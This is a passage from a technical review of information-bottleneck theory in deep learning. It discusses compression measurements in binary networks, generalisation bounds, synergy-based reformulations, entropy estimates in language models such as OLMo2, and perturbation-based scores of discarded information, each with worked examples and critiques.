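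On the MNIST digits, I(X;T) fell slightly in a ReLU network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 units to 2. Its accuracy was at most about 90 per cent. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95 per cent, but kept nearly all the images distinct until the last layer. The more accurate networks therefore discarded less information, although the two-unit layer may have limited the narrower network's accuracy for other reasons.

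### The 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger carried out 125 experiments, with three training runs each, and analysed only layers small enough for fairly reliable estimates. They used the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The hidden fully connected layers had binary activations, but the weights could take any value. Some networks also had ordinary convolutional layers before the binary ones.

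A binary unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 when its total input passes zero, and its slope is zero everywhere else, so ordinary training would get no gradient from it. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore treated the slope as 1 for total inputs between −1 and 1, and as zero otherwise. Each network trained for 3,000 epochs. Many of the experiments tested eleven strengths of weight decay, from none to a coefficient of 2.

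They measured compression as the share of the highest I(X;T) that the layer had lost by the end of training:

compression factor = (I_max − I_end) / I_max.

Here I_end is the average over the last 50 epochs. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 4 has a compression factor of 50 per cent. All the datasets and groups of networks showed some compression, and the factor was at least 25 per cent in a large majority of the experiments. Stronger weight decay tended to increase the factor, most clearly on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10.

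The factor does not show when the loss happened. It is positive whenever a layer ends below its peak, even if I(X;T) is rising again by then. Nothnagel and Geiger describe three networks with very different histories:

- A fully connected network on MNIST lost most of the information within the first hundred epochs. It ended slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had settled on little more than one pattern of zeros and ones for each digit. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent.
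- In a smaller network on FashionMNIST, I(X;T) in the last hidden layer fell and then climbed back towards the value in the layer before. Two layers with the same entropy hold the same information in different codes, so the last one had become nearly redundant. This network reached 83.0 per cent.
- A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 lost information about X early, before it had gained much about Y. It reached only 53.3 per cent.

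In all three, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch, so none of them matches the 2017 sequence of a short rise and a long, slow fall. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that random starting weights give a binary layer random patterns of zeros and ones, which have high entropy. Binned estimates for continuous activations start low instead, because the activations are small at first.

The amount of information a network starts with could also explain much of the disagreement with Nguyen and Choi. Their random units start with almost no information and gain it, while deterministic binary units start with a lot and lose some. Both kinds of network may be moving towards the amount their task and architecture allow, in which case whether a researcher sees compression depends largely on whether the network starts above or below that amount. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. The results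 do show that real compression is common in small binary networks and does not have to occur in a separate late phase.

### Small because clean, or small because uninformative

To test whether compressed representations do better, Nothnagel and Geiger ranked the networks in each group by I(X;T) at the end of training and by accuracy on held-out examples, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A negative correlation means networks that kept less information tended to be more accurate. The table gives the correlations for the last hidden layer, with asterisks marking those that are not statistically significant.

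| Networks | 2017 task | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four narrow layers (10, 8, 6, 4 units) | 0.55 | | | |
| Wide first layer, then 20, 20, 20, 10 | | −0.76 | −0.36 | |
| Small (50, 10, 10) | | 0.38 | 0.77 | |
| Convolutional (LeNet5) | | −0.57 | −0.29* | −0.64 |
| Convolutional, smaller | | | | −0.26* |
| Convolutional, several widths | | | | 0.49 |
| Narrow layer before the last | | 0.68 | 0.86 | |
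| Narrow layer in the middle | | 0.78 | 0.60 | |

The correlations range from −0.76 to +0.86, with several strong ones at each end. On the 2017 task, where the theory began, networks that kept more information were more accurate, and this held in all four hidden layers.

A narrow layer explains some of the positive correlations. The networks in the last two rows contain one layer whose width varied between 2 and 10 units. A layer of two binary units has only four possible patterns, so the rest of the network can give at most four different answers. With ten equally common classes, the network's accuracy cannot exceed 40 per cent. By the data processing inequality, later layers cannot hold more than 2 bits. Such a narrow layer therefore limits both information and accuracy. But the remaining rows still include strong correlations of both signs, from −0.76 to +0.77.

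Nothnagel and Geiger explain the mixed signs by pointing out that a representation can be small for two reasons. It may have lost only irrelevant details, or it may have lost what the task needs. The total I(X;T) does not separate these cases, but it has two parts:

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

The second part, often called superfluous information, is the information about the input that remains once the label is known. In the earlier example with three binary digits, Y is the first digit, so the first digit is entirely useful information and the second is entirely superfluous.

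The correlation also depends on which networks a researcher compares. For example, four networks with increasing weight decay might keep 9, 7, 5 and 3 bits and reach accuracies of 80, 90, 85 and 60 per cent. The first overfits, and the last two have lost useful information. The correlation between bits kept and accuracy is negative across the first two networks and positive across the last three. Nothnagel and Geiger describe a similar pattern in the smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where accuracy first rose and then fell as weight decay increased.

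But weight decay did not always reduce information. In the MNIST networks with a correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay was associated with more information and lower accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger call such increases surprising and do not explain them, so the distinction between clean and uninformative representations does not account for every result.

These experiments compare accuracy, which falls when a network underfits. The mathematical arguments for compression bound only the generalisation gap, the difference between training error and error on new examples. This gap is small even for a network that outputs a constant. The positive correlations are therefore evidence against the idea that a smaller representation is generally better, but they do not contradict a bound on the gap.

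### A bound that allows for a learned representation

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, set out to repair the input-compression bound, whose main weakness was that it treated the representation as fixed before training. They first improved the bound for that simpler case. This can happen in practice, for example when a company trains the early layers on public images and then uses its own data to train only the last few. With high probability over n training examples,

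gap ≤ G₃ √[(I(X;T|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n] + G₁/√n.

According to the paper, the quantities G₁, G₂ and G₃ grow at most logarithmically as n increases. The new bound uses only the superfluous information, so a layer can in principle keep everything about the label without loosening the bound. It also grows much more slowly with information than the original bound, in which removing 6 bits was equivalent to having 64 times as many examples. In the new bound, going from 12 superfluous bits to 6 is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of examples, if the other quantities stay the same.

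When a network learns its representation from the training examples, the bound needs a second term. Let φ be the part of the network that turns X into T, and S the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues replace I(X;T|Y) by

I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S).

The added term measures how much the learned layers depend on the particular training set, and G₁ now grows with it as well. The proof counts the versions of φ that training is likely to produce, about 2 to the power I(φ;S), and requires the guarantee to hold for all of them at once. The weights of the network that memorises its training labels contain a lot of information about the training set, so the bound no longer implies a small gap for that network.

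The two terms tend to change in opposite directions with depth. A deeper layer usually keeps less information about the input, but more weights come before it, and those weights can contain more information about the training set. The bound applies to every layer, so the best guarantee comes from the layer where the bound is lowest.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also address the arbitrary choice of bins. If I(X;T) is infinite, they allow a binned version of the representation but add a penalty for how much the loss can change when later layers receive the binned activations. Wider bins reduce the information but can increase the penalty. In a saturated tanh layer, for example, merging nearly identical outputs adds no penalty if the differences between them have no effect on later layers, but adds a large one if later layers magnify those differences.

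### Doubts about the bound

The square-root formula can look much stronger than it is. Suppose there are 2²⁰ equally likely inputs, about a million, and two labels, each assigned to half the inputs with no pattern. A layer passes on the input unchanged, and the rest of the network stores the label of each training example. The superfluous information is 19 bits. With 10,000 examples, the main square root, leaving out G₂, is about 0.04. But the network makes no errors on the training examples and does no better than chance on nearly all new inputs, so the real gap is about 0.5, and the quantities labelled G must make up the difference.

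Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, examined the definitions of these quantities and raised three concerns:

- I(φ;S) may grow as the training set grows, and the paper does not show that it stays limited.
- G₂ contains further entropy terms. Adding them turns the sum in the bound into H(T|Y) + H(φ), the full entropy of the representation given the label plus the full entropy of the learned layers.
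- G₃ may grow exponentially with H(T|Y). As Sefidgaran and colleagues read the proof, it rules this out only when the probabilities of the different representations fall off quickly enough.

Replacing I(X;T|Y) with H(T|Y) makes no difference for a deterministic layer, because the two are equal. Replacing I(φ;S) with H(φ) could matter much more, since H(φ) also counts variation from random starting weights. The third concern would bring back the exponential growth that the new bound was meant to remove. It applies to the example above, where the million inputs are equally likely, so their probabilities do not fall off.

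Sefidgaran and colleagues offer a different bound, which depends on how many bits it takes to describe the representations of the training examples together with those of an equally large set of new examples. The description may use the labels, but it must treat all examples with the same label alike. If training images get the right label as their representation and new images get a random one, the description has to record which images have the wrong label, and its length grows in proportion to the number of examples. The bound then gives no useful guarantee, as it should. A version that allows small errors in the description also works for continuous deterministic layers, and its bound is lower when representations form tight clusters. This supports a link between compression and generalisation, but with compression measured by description length rather than I(X;T).

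### Why a bound does not show a cause

Even a correct bound gives only an upper limit on the generalisation gap. Low information can guarantee a small gap, but the gap may also be small when the information is high. To explain why ordinary networks generalise, researchers would have to show that the bound is low for those networks and that changing the information changes the gap when other influences stay the same. Kawaguchi and colleagues make the narrower claim that controlling the information is one way to control the gap, but "not the only or necessary way".

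Their experiments test how well the terms in the bound predict the gap. In the first, they trained 216 networks to sort points on a plane into five classes, using 50 training points each, and discarded 36 that fitted poorly. The last hidden layer had built-in randomness, and training held its estimated I(X;T) close to a fixed value. Superfluous information had a correlation of 0.38 with the gap, and adding the information about the training set raised this only to 0.41. These weak correlations are unsurprising because the design left little variation in I(X;T).

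The second experiment used 540 image networks trained on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with different depths, widths, batch sizes and weight decay. The gap in loss had a correlation of 0.71 with the lowest superfluous information in any layer, 0.29 with the information the whole network held about its training set, and 0.85 with the lowest sum of the two in any layer. But when Kawaguchi and colleagues compared rankings instead, the sum scored 0.86 and I(X;T) averaged over the layers scored 0.85, so including the information about the training set added very little.

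These image networks were deterministic, and the estimates again assumed noise that the networks did not have. The noise level was chosen partly so that the estimates fell with depth, as the data processing inequality requires of the true values. The correlations are evidence that the estimates can predict the generalisation gap. But depth, weight decay and batch size can change both the estimates and the gap, so the experiment does not show that lower information caused better generalisation.

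### Networks that cannot compress

Networks with invertible layers provide a more direct test of whether compression is necessary. One way to build such a layer is to split the activations into two halves, a and b, and output

a and b + f(a),

where f can be any network, including one with ReLU units. Anyone who has the output can calculate f(a) from the first half and subtract it from the second to recover b. The next layer can swap the halves, so that both change. However complicated f is, the layer loses nothing.

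In exact arithmetic, a stack of these layers keeps all the information about the input, whatever its weights. For digital images, which have finite entropy, I(X;T) therefore equals H(X) throughout training, so no estimator is needed and there can be no compression phase before the final classifier.

Geiger cites successful networks of this kind to support his conclusion that good generalisation does not require compression. These networks are stronger evidence than the convolutional networks that seem to keep every image distinct, because their design guarantees that they keep the information.

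Choosing one of ten classes leaves at most 3.3 bits of information, so compression does happen in the final step, as a defender of the original theory could reply. But this compression cannot explain why some classifiers generalise and others do not, because it happens in every network that outputs a class, including one that has memorised its training set.

Invertible networks don't contradict the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues. Their hidden layers retain the most superfluous information possible, H(X|Y), so the bound is weak when applied to them. It can still be applied to the output layer, where the compression term disappears and only the dependence on the training set remains. Invertible networks also don't rule out clustering, which can happen without any loss of information.

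### Replacing compression with synergy

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, keep the idea of a compression phase but change what the network compresses. Their theory uses synergy, the information that several parts of the input provide together but not separately. For example, if Y is 1 when exactly one of two random binary digits is 1, the two digits together determine Y, but neither alone gives any information about it.

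They measure synergy by taking out one input feature at a time. For N features,

synergy = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)],

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. In the example, I(X;Y) is 1 bit and every term in the sum is zero, so the synergy is 1 bit. If Y simply copies the first digit, the sum averages 1 bit and the synergy is zero.

The new bottleneck replaces I(X;T) with a complexity term,

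C = (1/2N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)].

Q combines the network's output with the correct label and gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance. C is low when the correct answers depend on all the features at once, and high when single features, or all the features but one, are enough to determine them.

In their binned charts, C fell during training with tanh, ReLU and three other activation functions, while I(X;T) fell only with tanh. They also reported compression in residual image networks on CIFAR-10 and in BERT, a language model they trained to classify news headlines. C cannot exceed H(Q), so it is finite whenever Q takes finitely many values. The theory therefore seems to answer two of the main objections, that I(X;T) can be infinite and that ReLU networks often do not compress.

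However, T does not appear in C, so each training run produces a single path on the new information plane, not one for each layer. Two networks that give the same outputs have the same C, even if one discards information early and the other has only invertible layers. We therefore cannot tell from a fall in C whether the layers compress.

For a network that classifies every example correctly, the theory treats Q as the same as Y, so C depends only on the task. With three random binary digits, for example, C is 0.5 bits if Y is the first digit and zero if Y records whether the number of ones is odd. This is a serious problem when researchers calculate C on training examples, as Westphal and colleagues did for the image networks and BERT, because a network that had memorised those examples would end with the same C as one that had generalised.

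They also proved that, for such a perfect network, the old bottleneck objective can never exceed the new one. The proof relies on C being no larger than I(X;T), but C and I(X;T) need not rise and fall together. In an invertible network, C can change while I(X;T) stays the same.

### Whether synergy explains generalisation

In their theoretical argument, Westphal and colleagues compare two functions of an input and independent noise. If the outputs contain the same total information about the input and noise together, the output of the more synergistic function contains less information about the two taken separately. They argue that this should help the function generalise, because less information about the input means less memorisation, and less information about the noise means a smoother function.

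The first step relies on the disputed link between compression and generalisation, for which they cite the original theory and the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues. The second step fails for one of their own examples, a function that records whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Knowing which digit the noise affected does not help predict the output, so the information about the noise alone is zero. But changing any single digit changes the output, so the function is as sensitive to small changes as it could be.

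They also tested the idea on image networks with 20 to 110 layers, trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. They then trained a second network to predict the first one's outputs from the unaltered images, and treated what it could not predict as synergy between the image and the alterations. Networks with more synergy had smaller generalisation gaps (correlation −0.79). However, the networks differed in depth, which may affect both synergy and the generalisation gap. This test also measured synergy between images and random alterations, whereas C measures synergy between input features.

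The new charts still depend on the estimator. With a kernel density estimator, C again fell for all five activation functions, but Westphal and colleagues could not interpret either the old or the new chart for the CIFAR-10 networks. With a third method, based on Gaussian distributions, they could not interpret either chart for those networks or for BERT.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, they used only 5,000 images, reduced each image to 50 numbers, and sorted each number into one of 30 bins. Any 49 of these binned numbers are probably enough to identify nearly every image in the sample. If so, the estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) is close to the entropy of Q whatever the network has learned, and half of the complexity term mostly tracks how varied the outputs are.

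C may still be a useful description of training. When Westphal and colleagues trained networks on digits altered to cause errors, C fell quickly under weak attacks and stayed high under the strongest, while the estimate of I(X;T) hardly differed between them. But the strongest attacks also prevented the networks from learning properly, and accuracy would show that too. The generalised theory replaces the claim that layers discard information with a claim about how outputs depend on combinations of features, and it leaves the original objections to I(X;T) unanswered.

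## Language models studied as lossy compressors

Most of the networks examined so far were small classifiers. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, ICLR 2026) applies the two-phase claim to language models with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It argues that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is lossy compression, like saving a photograph as a JPEG. On this account, the model first gains information about inputs and targets, then discards information about the inputs until it is close to the best possible trade-off between compressing the inputs and predicting the targets.

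Researchers also use "compression" in other senses. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used language models as lossless compressors, so compression there reflects how well the models predict text. In a companion post, *i am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin (2026) compared the training data with the weights, pointing out that tens of terabytes of text produce a model of a few gigabytes. The experiments in *Learning is Forgetting* measure only how much the representation of one token reveals about the few tokens around it.

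### The soft-entropy estimator

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes a representation of every token in every layer. In the largest model of the study, each representation has 5,120 numbers and there are 64 layers, so binning every unit would take far too much memory. Conklin and colleagues instead used soft entropy, a method from an earlier thesis by Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*. It has five steps:

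1. Divide each representation t by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw 100 random directions w₁, …, w₁₀₀.
3. Calculate the cosine between t and each of them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.
4. Turn the cosines into shares that add up to 1, using pᵢ = exp(cos(t,wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(t,wⱼ)/ε).
5. Average the shares over all the tokens in the sample and take the entropy of the result.

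Conklin and colleagues divide this entropy by its maximum, log 100, and average the result over the layers. To estimate I(X;T), they repeat the calculation separately for each value of X, average those entropies weighted by how common each value is, and subtract that average from the overall entropy.

In an example with two-unit representations, the reference directions are north, east, south and west, and ε is 0.5. A representation that points east gets shares of 0.776 for east, 0.105 each for north and south, and 0.014 for west. The entropy of these shares is 1.05 bits. If there are two equally common tokens, one whose representation always points east and one whose representation always points west, the averaged shares are 0.395 each for east and west and 0.105 each for north and south, with an entropy of 1.74 bits. The estimate of I(X;T) is the difference between the two entropies, 0.69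 bits. The true value is 1 bit, because the direction identifies the token.

With ε = 0.1 the estimate is almost exactly 1 bit, and with ε = 2 it is 0.08. This setting, the temperature, plays the same role as bin width in the earlier charts, so the estimates again depend on a scale that the researchers choose. Conklin and colleagues choose it by a rule, approximately

ε = 1 / √(2d ln 100),

where d is the number of units. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. With 5,120 units, a typical cosine is only about 0.014 in size, and a fixed temperature would make large models look more evenly spread than small ones. The rule sets ε to about 0.005 in this case, which turns typical cosines into numbers around 3 and makes the shares clearly unequal.

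Conklin tested the estimator on samples from Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, because their entropy has an exact formula. With only 100 samples it was more accurate than binning or clustering, but clustering was slightly better overall, particularly in the higher dimensions. He acknowledged that mixtures of Gaussians would resemble a model's representations more closely, but their entropy has no exact formula. The largest model in the 2026 study has 20 times as many dimensions as the largest test. Conklin and colleagues claim only to provide a value for a given sample of text that allows comparisons between models, not to recover the true entropy of a model's representations.

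### Short sequences in place of the full context

The input to a language model is all the preceding text, here up to 512 tokens. Most texts of that length occur only once, so there are no repeated occurrences to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore use the last one to four tokens as a proxy for the full text. For example, at "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat", one-token labels make X "sat" and Y "on", while two-token labels make X "cat sat" and Y "on the". T is the representation at "sat" in both cases. The target covers more than the next token because later positions also draw on this representation during training, so errors in later predictions help shape it.

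They call I(X;T) complexity and I(T;Y) expressivity, and summarise a model by their ratio:

optimality = I(T;Y) / I(X;T).

A ratio of 1 puts the model on the diagonal of the information plane, where it has as much information about the target as about the input. Here each saved copy of a model gives one point, averaged over all its layers, whereas the 2017 charts had one point per layer.

### Training curves at three sizes

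The main experiments used OLMo2, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout pre-training. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text, through each copy.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rose at first. In a second phase, starting when the prediction error began to level off, I(X;T) fell while I(T;Y), measured with one-token labels, stayed roughly the same. In an interview reported in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* (Bhatia, 2026), Conklin said this path resembles the numeral 7. With labels of three or four tokens, both quantities fell in the second phase.

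The 32-billion-parameter model also expanded and then moved towards the diagonal. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, but then its path oscillated and drifted slowly away from the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity, and they describe compression as difficult for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

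Two other model families complicate this threshold. Among the Pythia models, all trained on about 300 billion tokens, the 1.4-billion-parameter model expanded and then compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, trained on 11 trillion tokens, also expanded and then compressed, but it did not get close to the diagonal.

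Conklin and colleagues explain these cases by the amount of training data. The larger Pythia model was trained on about 43 tokens per parameter, which they consider too few, and the smaller one on about 210. The smallest OLMo2 model was trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter and SmolLM2 on about 6,500, which may be more than models of their size can compress. The explanation is plausible, but it allows either too little or too much data to account for a missing compression phase. Testing it would require training one model design on several amounts of data, because these model families also differ in their text and training methods.

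The two phases appear to be robust for the 7-billion-parameter model. They remained when Conklin and colleagues used 50 reference directions instead of 100, used two other collections of text, or gave rare and common labels equal weight. None of these checks varied the temperature.

### Does the ratio show optimal compression?

With one-token labels, I(X;T) can fall without any loss of information about the full input. For example, if the representations of "bank" start to point in different directions in texts about rivers and texts about money, they gain information about the context, but I(X;T) falls because the direction depends less on the token alone. Conklin saw signs of this in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Early in training, different tokens moved into separate regions. Later they overlapped more, while two- and three-token sequences became easier to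 separate, and the overall entropy showed no lasting fall. The fall in the OLMo2 curves with three-token labels is better evidence of compression because those labels include some context, but they still cover only three of up to 512 tokens.

The diagonal is also a poor approximation of the best possible trade-off, and Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true curve can lie below it. Suppose X is a fair binary digit and Y copies it 90 per cent of the time. A representation that keeps X exactly has I(X;T) = 1 bit and I(T;Y) = 0.53 bits. It is on the true curve, because nothing computed from X can contain more information about Y, yet its "optimality" ratio is only 0.53. Adding noise to the representation raises the ratio, towards a limit of 0.64 as I(X;T) approaches zero. The ratio is therefore biased towards representations that keep very little, even when fuller ones are equally optimal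 in the bottleneck sense.

Conklin and colleagues answer that the true curve was too hard to compute for their largest vocabularies. For vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, they computed it and found that it stops rising at a normalised I(X;T) of about 0.7. The highest one-token complexity of any model was 0.15, so they treat the relevant part of the curve as a straight line. But the point where the curve stops rising does not determine its slope near the start. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that the rising part is straight when Y is a function of X, but the next token in ordinary text is not a function of the current one.

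The diagonal is also not a strict limit when X is only part of the input. In an artificial text that alternates between two randomly chosen tokens, a representation that kept only the preceding token would predict the next token perfectly but contain no information about the current one, so the ratio would be infinite. The data processing inequality rules this out only if T depends on Y's context through X alone, but a transformer also uses earlier tokens.

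Another problem is that inputs and targets come from the same text. Conklin and colleagues say both quantities fall with longer labels because the text before a position has nearly the same distribution as the text after it, so a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. They also report that models lie closer to the diagonal with longer labels, and attribute this to pressure to represent tokens in context.

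Rare sequences could produce the same result. In the east–west example, suppose that each representation occurs once, with its own input label and its own target label. Both information estimates are then 0.69 bits and the ratio is exactly 1, even if the labels are random. Longer labels are more likely to occur only once or twice. Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for labels of up to three tokens settled after about 5,000 samples, and they warn that the four-token estimates are noisy. But stable estimates can still be biased, so a ratio close to 1 with long labels is weak evidence of optimal compression. The problem is much smaller with one-token labels.

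The estimator uses only the direction of each representation, so rescaling all the representations does not change the estimate. This is an advantage over the binned charts of 2017. But if a layer moved information from the direction of its representations to their length, the estimate would record a loss. Conklin and colleagues reply that language researchers commonly compare directions, and that some work has found length mainly reflects word frequency, though frequency is still information about the input. They avoided ordinary distances because those would require an extra pass through the data to find how far the representations extend.

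### Benchmark scores of 47 models

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished open-weight models from six families. They calculated rank correlations between each of four measures and the models' average performance on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The first three measures use one-token labels and C4 text.

| Measure | Correlation with average benchmark score |
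|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, I(T;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Optimality, I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the mutual information between T and a label for whether people preferred or rejected a response. The strongest correlation in the study therefore concerns information that models retain, and is not evidence that discarding information helps. The preferred responses in the dataset were often the more correct ones, so a model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones would probably do well on both this measure and the benchmarks.

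Optimality predicted scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not on IFEval (correlation 0.07), which tests whether models follow precise instructions about things like format and word count. Preference information did predict IFEval scores (correlation 0.39). This fits the usual training process, in which models learn to follow instructions mainly after pre-training. That later training consistently increased preference information in the Llama models, but in the Gemma models the effect was clear only in the latest release, Gemma 3.

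Size could explain part of the correlation between optimality and benchmark scores, since larger models tend to score higher and the larger OLMo2 models got closer to the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues therefore also calculated partial correlations, which hold the number of parameters constant, to test whether the more "optimal" of two equally large models tends to score higher. If size had a correlation of 0.6 with both optimality and benchmark scores, for instance, this adjustment would reduce a correlation of 0.52 between those two to 0.25. The correlations in the table are unadjusted, so they don't isolate the effect of compression.

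Models of the same size would still differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and in their post-training. Models from one family also share much of their design and data, so 47 models provide less independent evidence than 47 unrelated models would.

The study did not test whether changing a model's compression changes its performance, and no independent replication has settled the question. Conklin and colleagues propose using optimality to decide when to stop pre-training or which saved copy to keep, but leave testing both ideas to future work. In the interview with Bhatia, Conklin went further and called behaviour "a bad proxy" for whether a model has meaningfully learned something. But the evidence that optimality matters is its correlation with benchmark scores, which also measure behaviour. To show that optimality measures something the benchmarks miss, researchers would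 have to compare models with equal scores but different optimality on new kinds of tasks.

### Entropy from layer to layer

Researchers had applied the bottleneck to transformers before, but mostly to compare layers. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, estimated information by clustering representations, because binning was already impractical for a transformer with six layers of 512 units. Their summary, *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), reports that the result depended on the training task. Models trained to predict the next token lost information about earlier tokens from layer to layer as they formed a prediction. Models trained to fill in hidden tokens first encoded the context and then reconstructed the token. Translation models changed their representations less.

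*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which Shwartz-Ziv coauthored, studied larger models with a measure similar to the Rényi entropy that Wickstrøm and colleagues used. It puts the representations of all the tokens in a text into a matrix Z, one per row, and applies the same entropy formula to the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, each divided by their sum. The result is low when most of the representations' strength lies in a few directions. It measures how varied a layer's representations are, but doesn't estimate what they reveal about the input X or the target Y, since neither appears in the formula.

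In Pythia, this entropy dropped in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models. BERT's entropy stayed high across its layers. An image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture had a similar dip, but other image transformers did not. Skean and colleagues concluded that predicting a sequence step by step causes the dip. They also measured entropy within each layer and traced most of the dip to residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input.

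They also used each layer's representations for 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 per cent. They suggest that middle layers discard noise while keeping what matters. However, the last layer is used to predict the next token, so it could be less suited to other tasks whether or not the middle layers compress.

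Lower entropy also does not by itself identify a better representation. Skean and colleagues interpret low entropy in the middle layers as useful filtering. But when they compared the language model Qwen 2.5 with a version given further training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, the further-trained version had higher entropy, which they interpret as keeping more context. Both interpretations may be right for their own case.

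Matrix entropy can change sharply in a layer while soft entropy stays the same. If three tokens have representations of equal length at right angles to one another, the matrix entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If one representation becomes ten times as long, the eigenvalue shares become 100/102, 1/102 and 1/102, and the matrix entropy falls to 0.16 bits. Soft entropy does not change, because the directions are the same. The three tokens also remain distinguishable, so matrix entropy can fall without any loss of information.

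The dip recurs in newer models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found high entropy in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then a sharp drop and a rise to a peak around layer 27. Qwen3 4B had a similar pattern, with its peak at layer 28. The study's aim was to find informative layers for speeding up text generation, and it favoured high-entropy layers in the second half of the network.

*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* compared the weight changes that would reduce a language model's prediction error with those that would reduce its matrix entropy. During pre-training, the two repeatedly alternated between agreeing and conflicting. This suggests many short cycles rather than the one long expansion followed by one long compression that Conklin and colleagues found. The study also introduced a training method that deliberately switches between the two goals, so researchers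 can test the effect of compression by changing it.

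## Measuring what a layer discards by perturbing its input

A researcher diagnosing a trained network wants to know which parts of a particular photograph or sentence a given layer still uses, a narrower question than whether training compresses. One way to answer it is to perturb the input and measure how much the layer's representation changes. If a pixel can change a great deal while the representation hardly changes, the layer has discarded most of the detail in that pixel.

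Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, developed a score of this kind for the words in a sentence. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, did the same for the pixels in an image. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University worked on both papers, and his group later used the score to compare architectures and training methods.

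### The largest noise a layer tolerates

The method adds independent Gaussian noise to every part of an input x, with its own standard deviation σᵢ for part i. It looks for the largest noise that leaves the layer's representation almost unchanged:

maximise Σ log σᵢ, subject to E‖T(x + noise) − T(x)‖² = ε.

Here T(x) is the representation of the undisturbed input, E is the average over the noise, and ε is the tolerance. The information discarded at pixel i is then the entropy of its noise,

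Hᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe).

A word enters a language network as a list of numbers called an embedding, and all the numbers for one word share the same σ.

Guan and colleagues start from H(X|T), which is large if many different inputs could have produced the same representation. Nobody can calculate the distribution of those inputs for a deep network, so the method replaces it with the widest Gaussian distribution around the input x whose samples all give nearly the same representation.

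In practice, Ma and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty and minimise

E‖T(x + σ∘z) − T(x)‖² / δ² − λ Σ log σᵢ,

where z is standard Gaussian noise and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the σᵢ. Every combination of input and layer needs its own run. To make layers comparable, they divide by δ², the average squared change in the representation when every pixel receives the same small noise. They then adjust λ until the permitted change is about 1.5 times δ².

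### A layer with two inputs

Suppose a layer computes T = 2a + 0.1b, and the permitted variance of T is 0.02. Independent noise on a and b gives T a variance of

4σ_a² + 0.01σ_b².

The sum of logarithms is largest when each input uses 0.01, half of the allowance, which gives σ_a = 0.05 and σ_b = 1. The scores differ by log₂(1/0.05), so on this measure the layer discards about 4.3 bits more about b than about a. The scores are −2.3 bits for a and 2.0 bits for b. A layer cannot discard a negative amount of information, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

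In any linear layer, σᵢ is inversely proportional to how strongly the representation responds to input i, so the score ranks inputs in the same order as the size of the gradient. Both papers present the method as an improvement on gradients, but within one layer its ranking can differ from the gradient's only if the network's response is nonlinear over the range of the noise.

The example also shows why the score measures local sensitivity rather than I(X;T). Suppose that a and b are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviations of 0.01 and 100, respectively, across inputs. Nearly all the variation in T then comes from b, so T provides about 9 bits of information about b and almost none about a. The score still ranks a as better preserved. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure relates to I(X;T) only within a small range of representations around a single input.

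Changing the tolerance can also change the ranking, unless the layer is linear. Quadrupling the tolerance in a linear layer doubles every σ and adds 1 bit to every score, so the ranking stays the same. But for the nonlinear layer T = a + b² at a = b = 0, a tolerance of 0.0009 on the squared change in T gives σ = 0.02 for a and 0.1 for b, so the layer appears to keep more about a. With a tolerance of 9, σ is 2.4 for a and 1 for b, and the layer appears to keep more about b.

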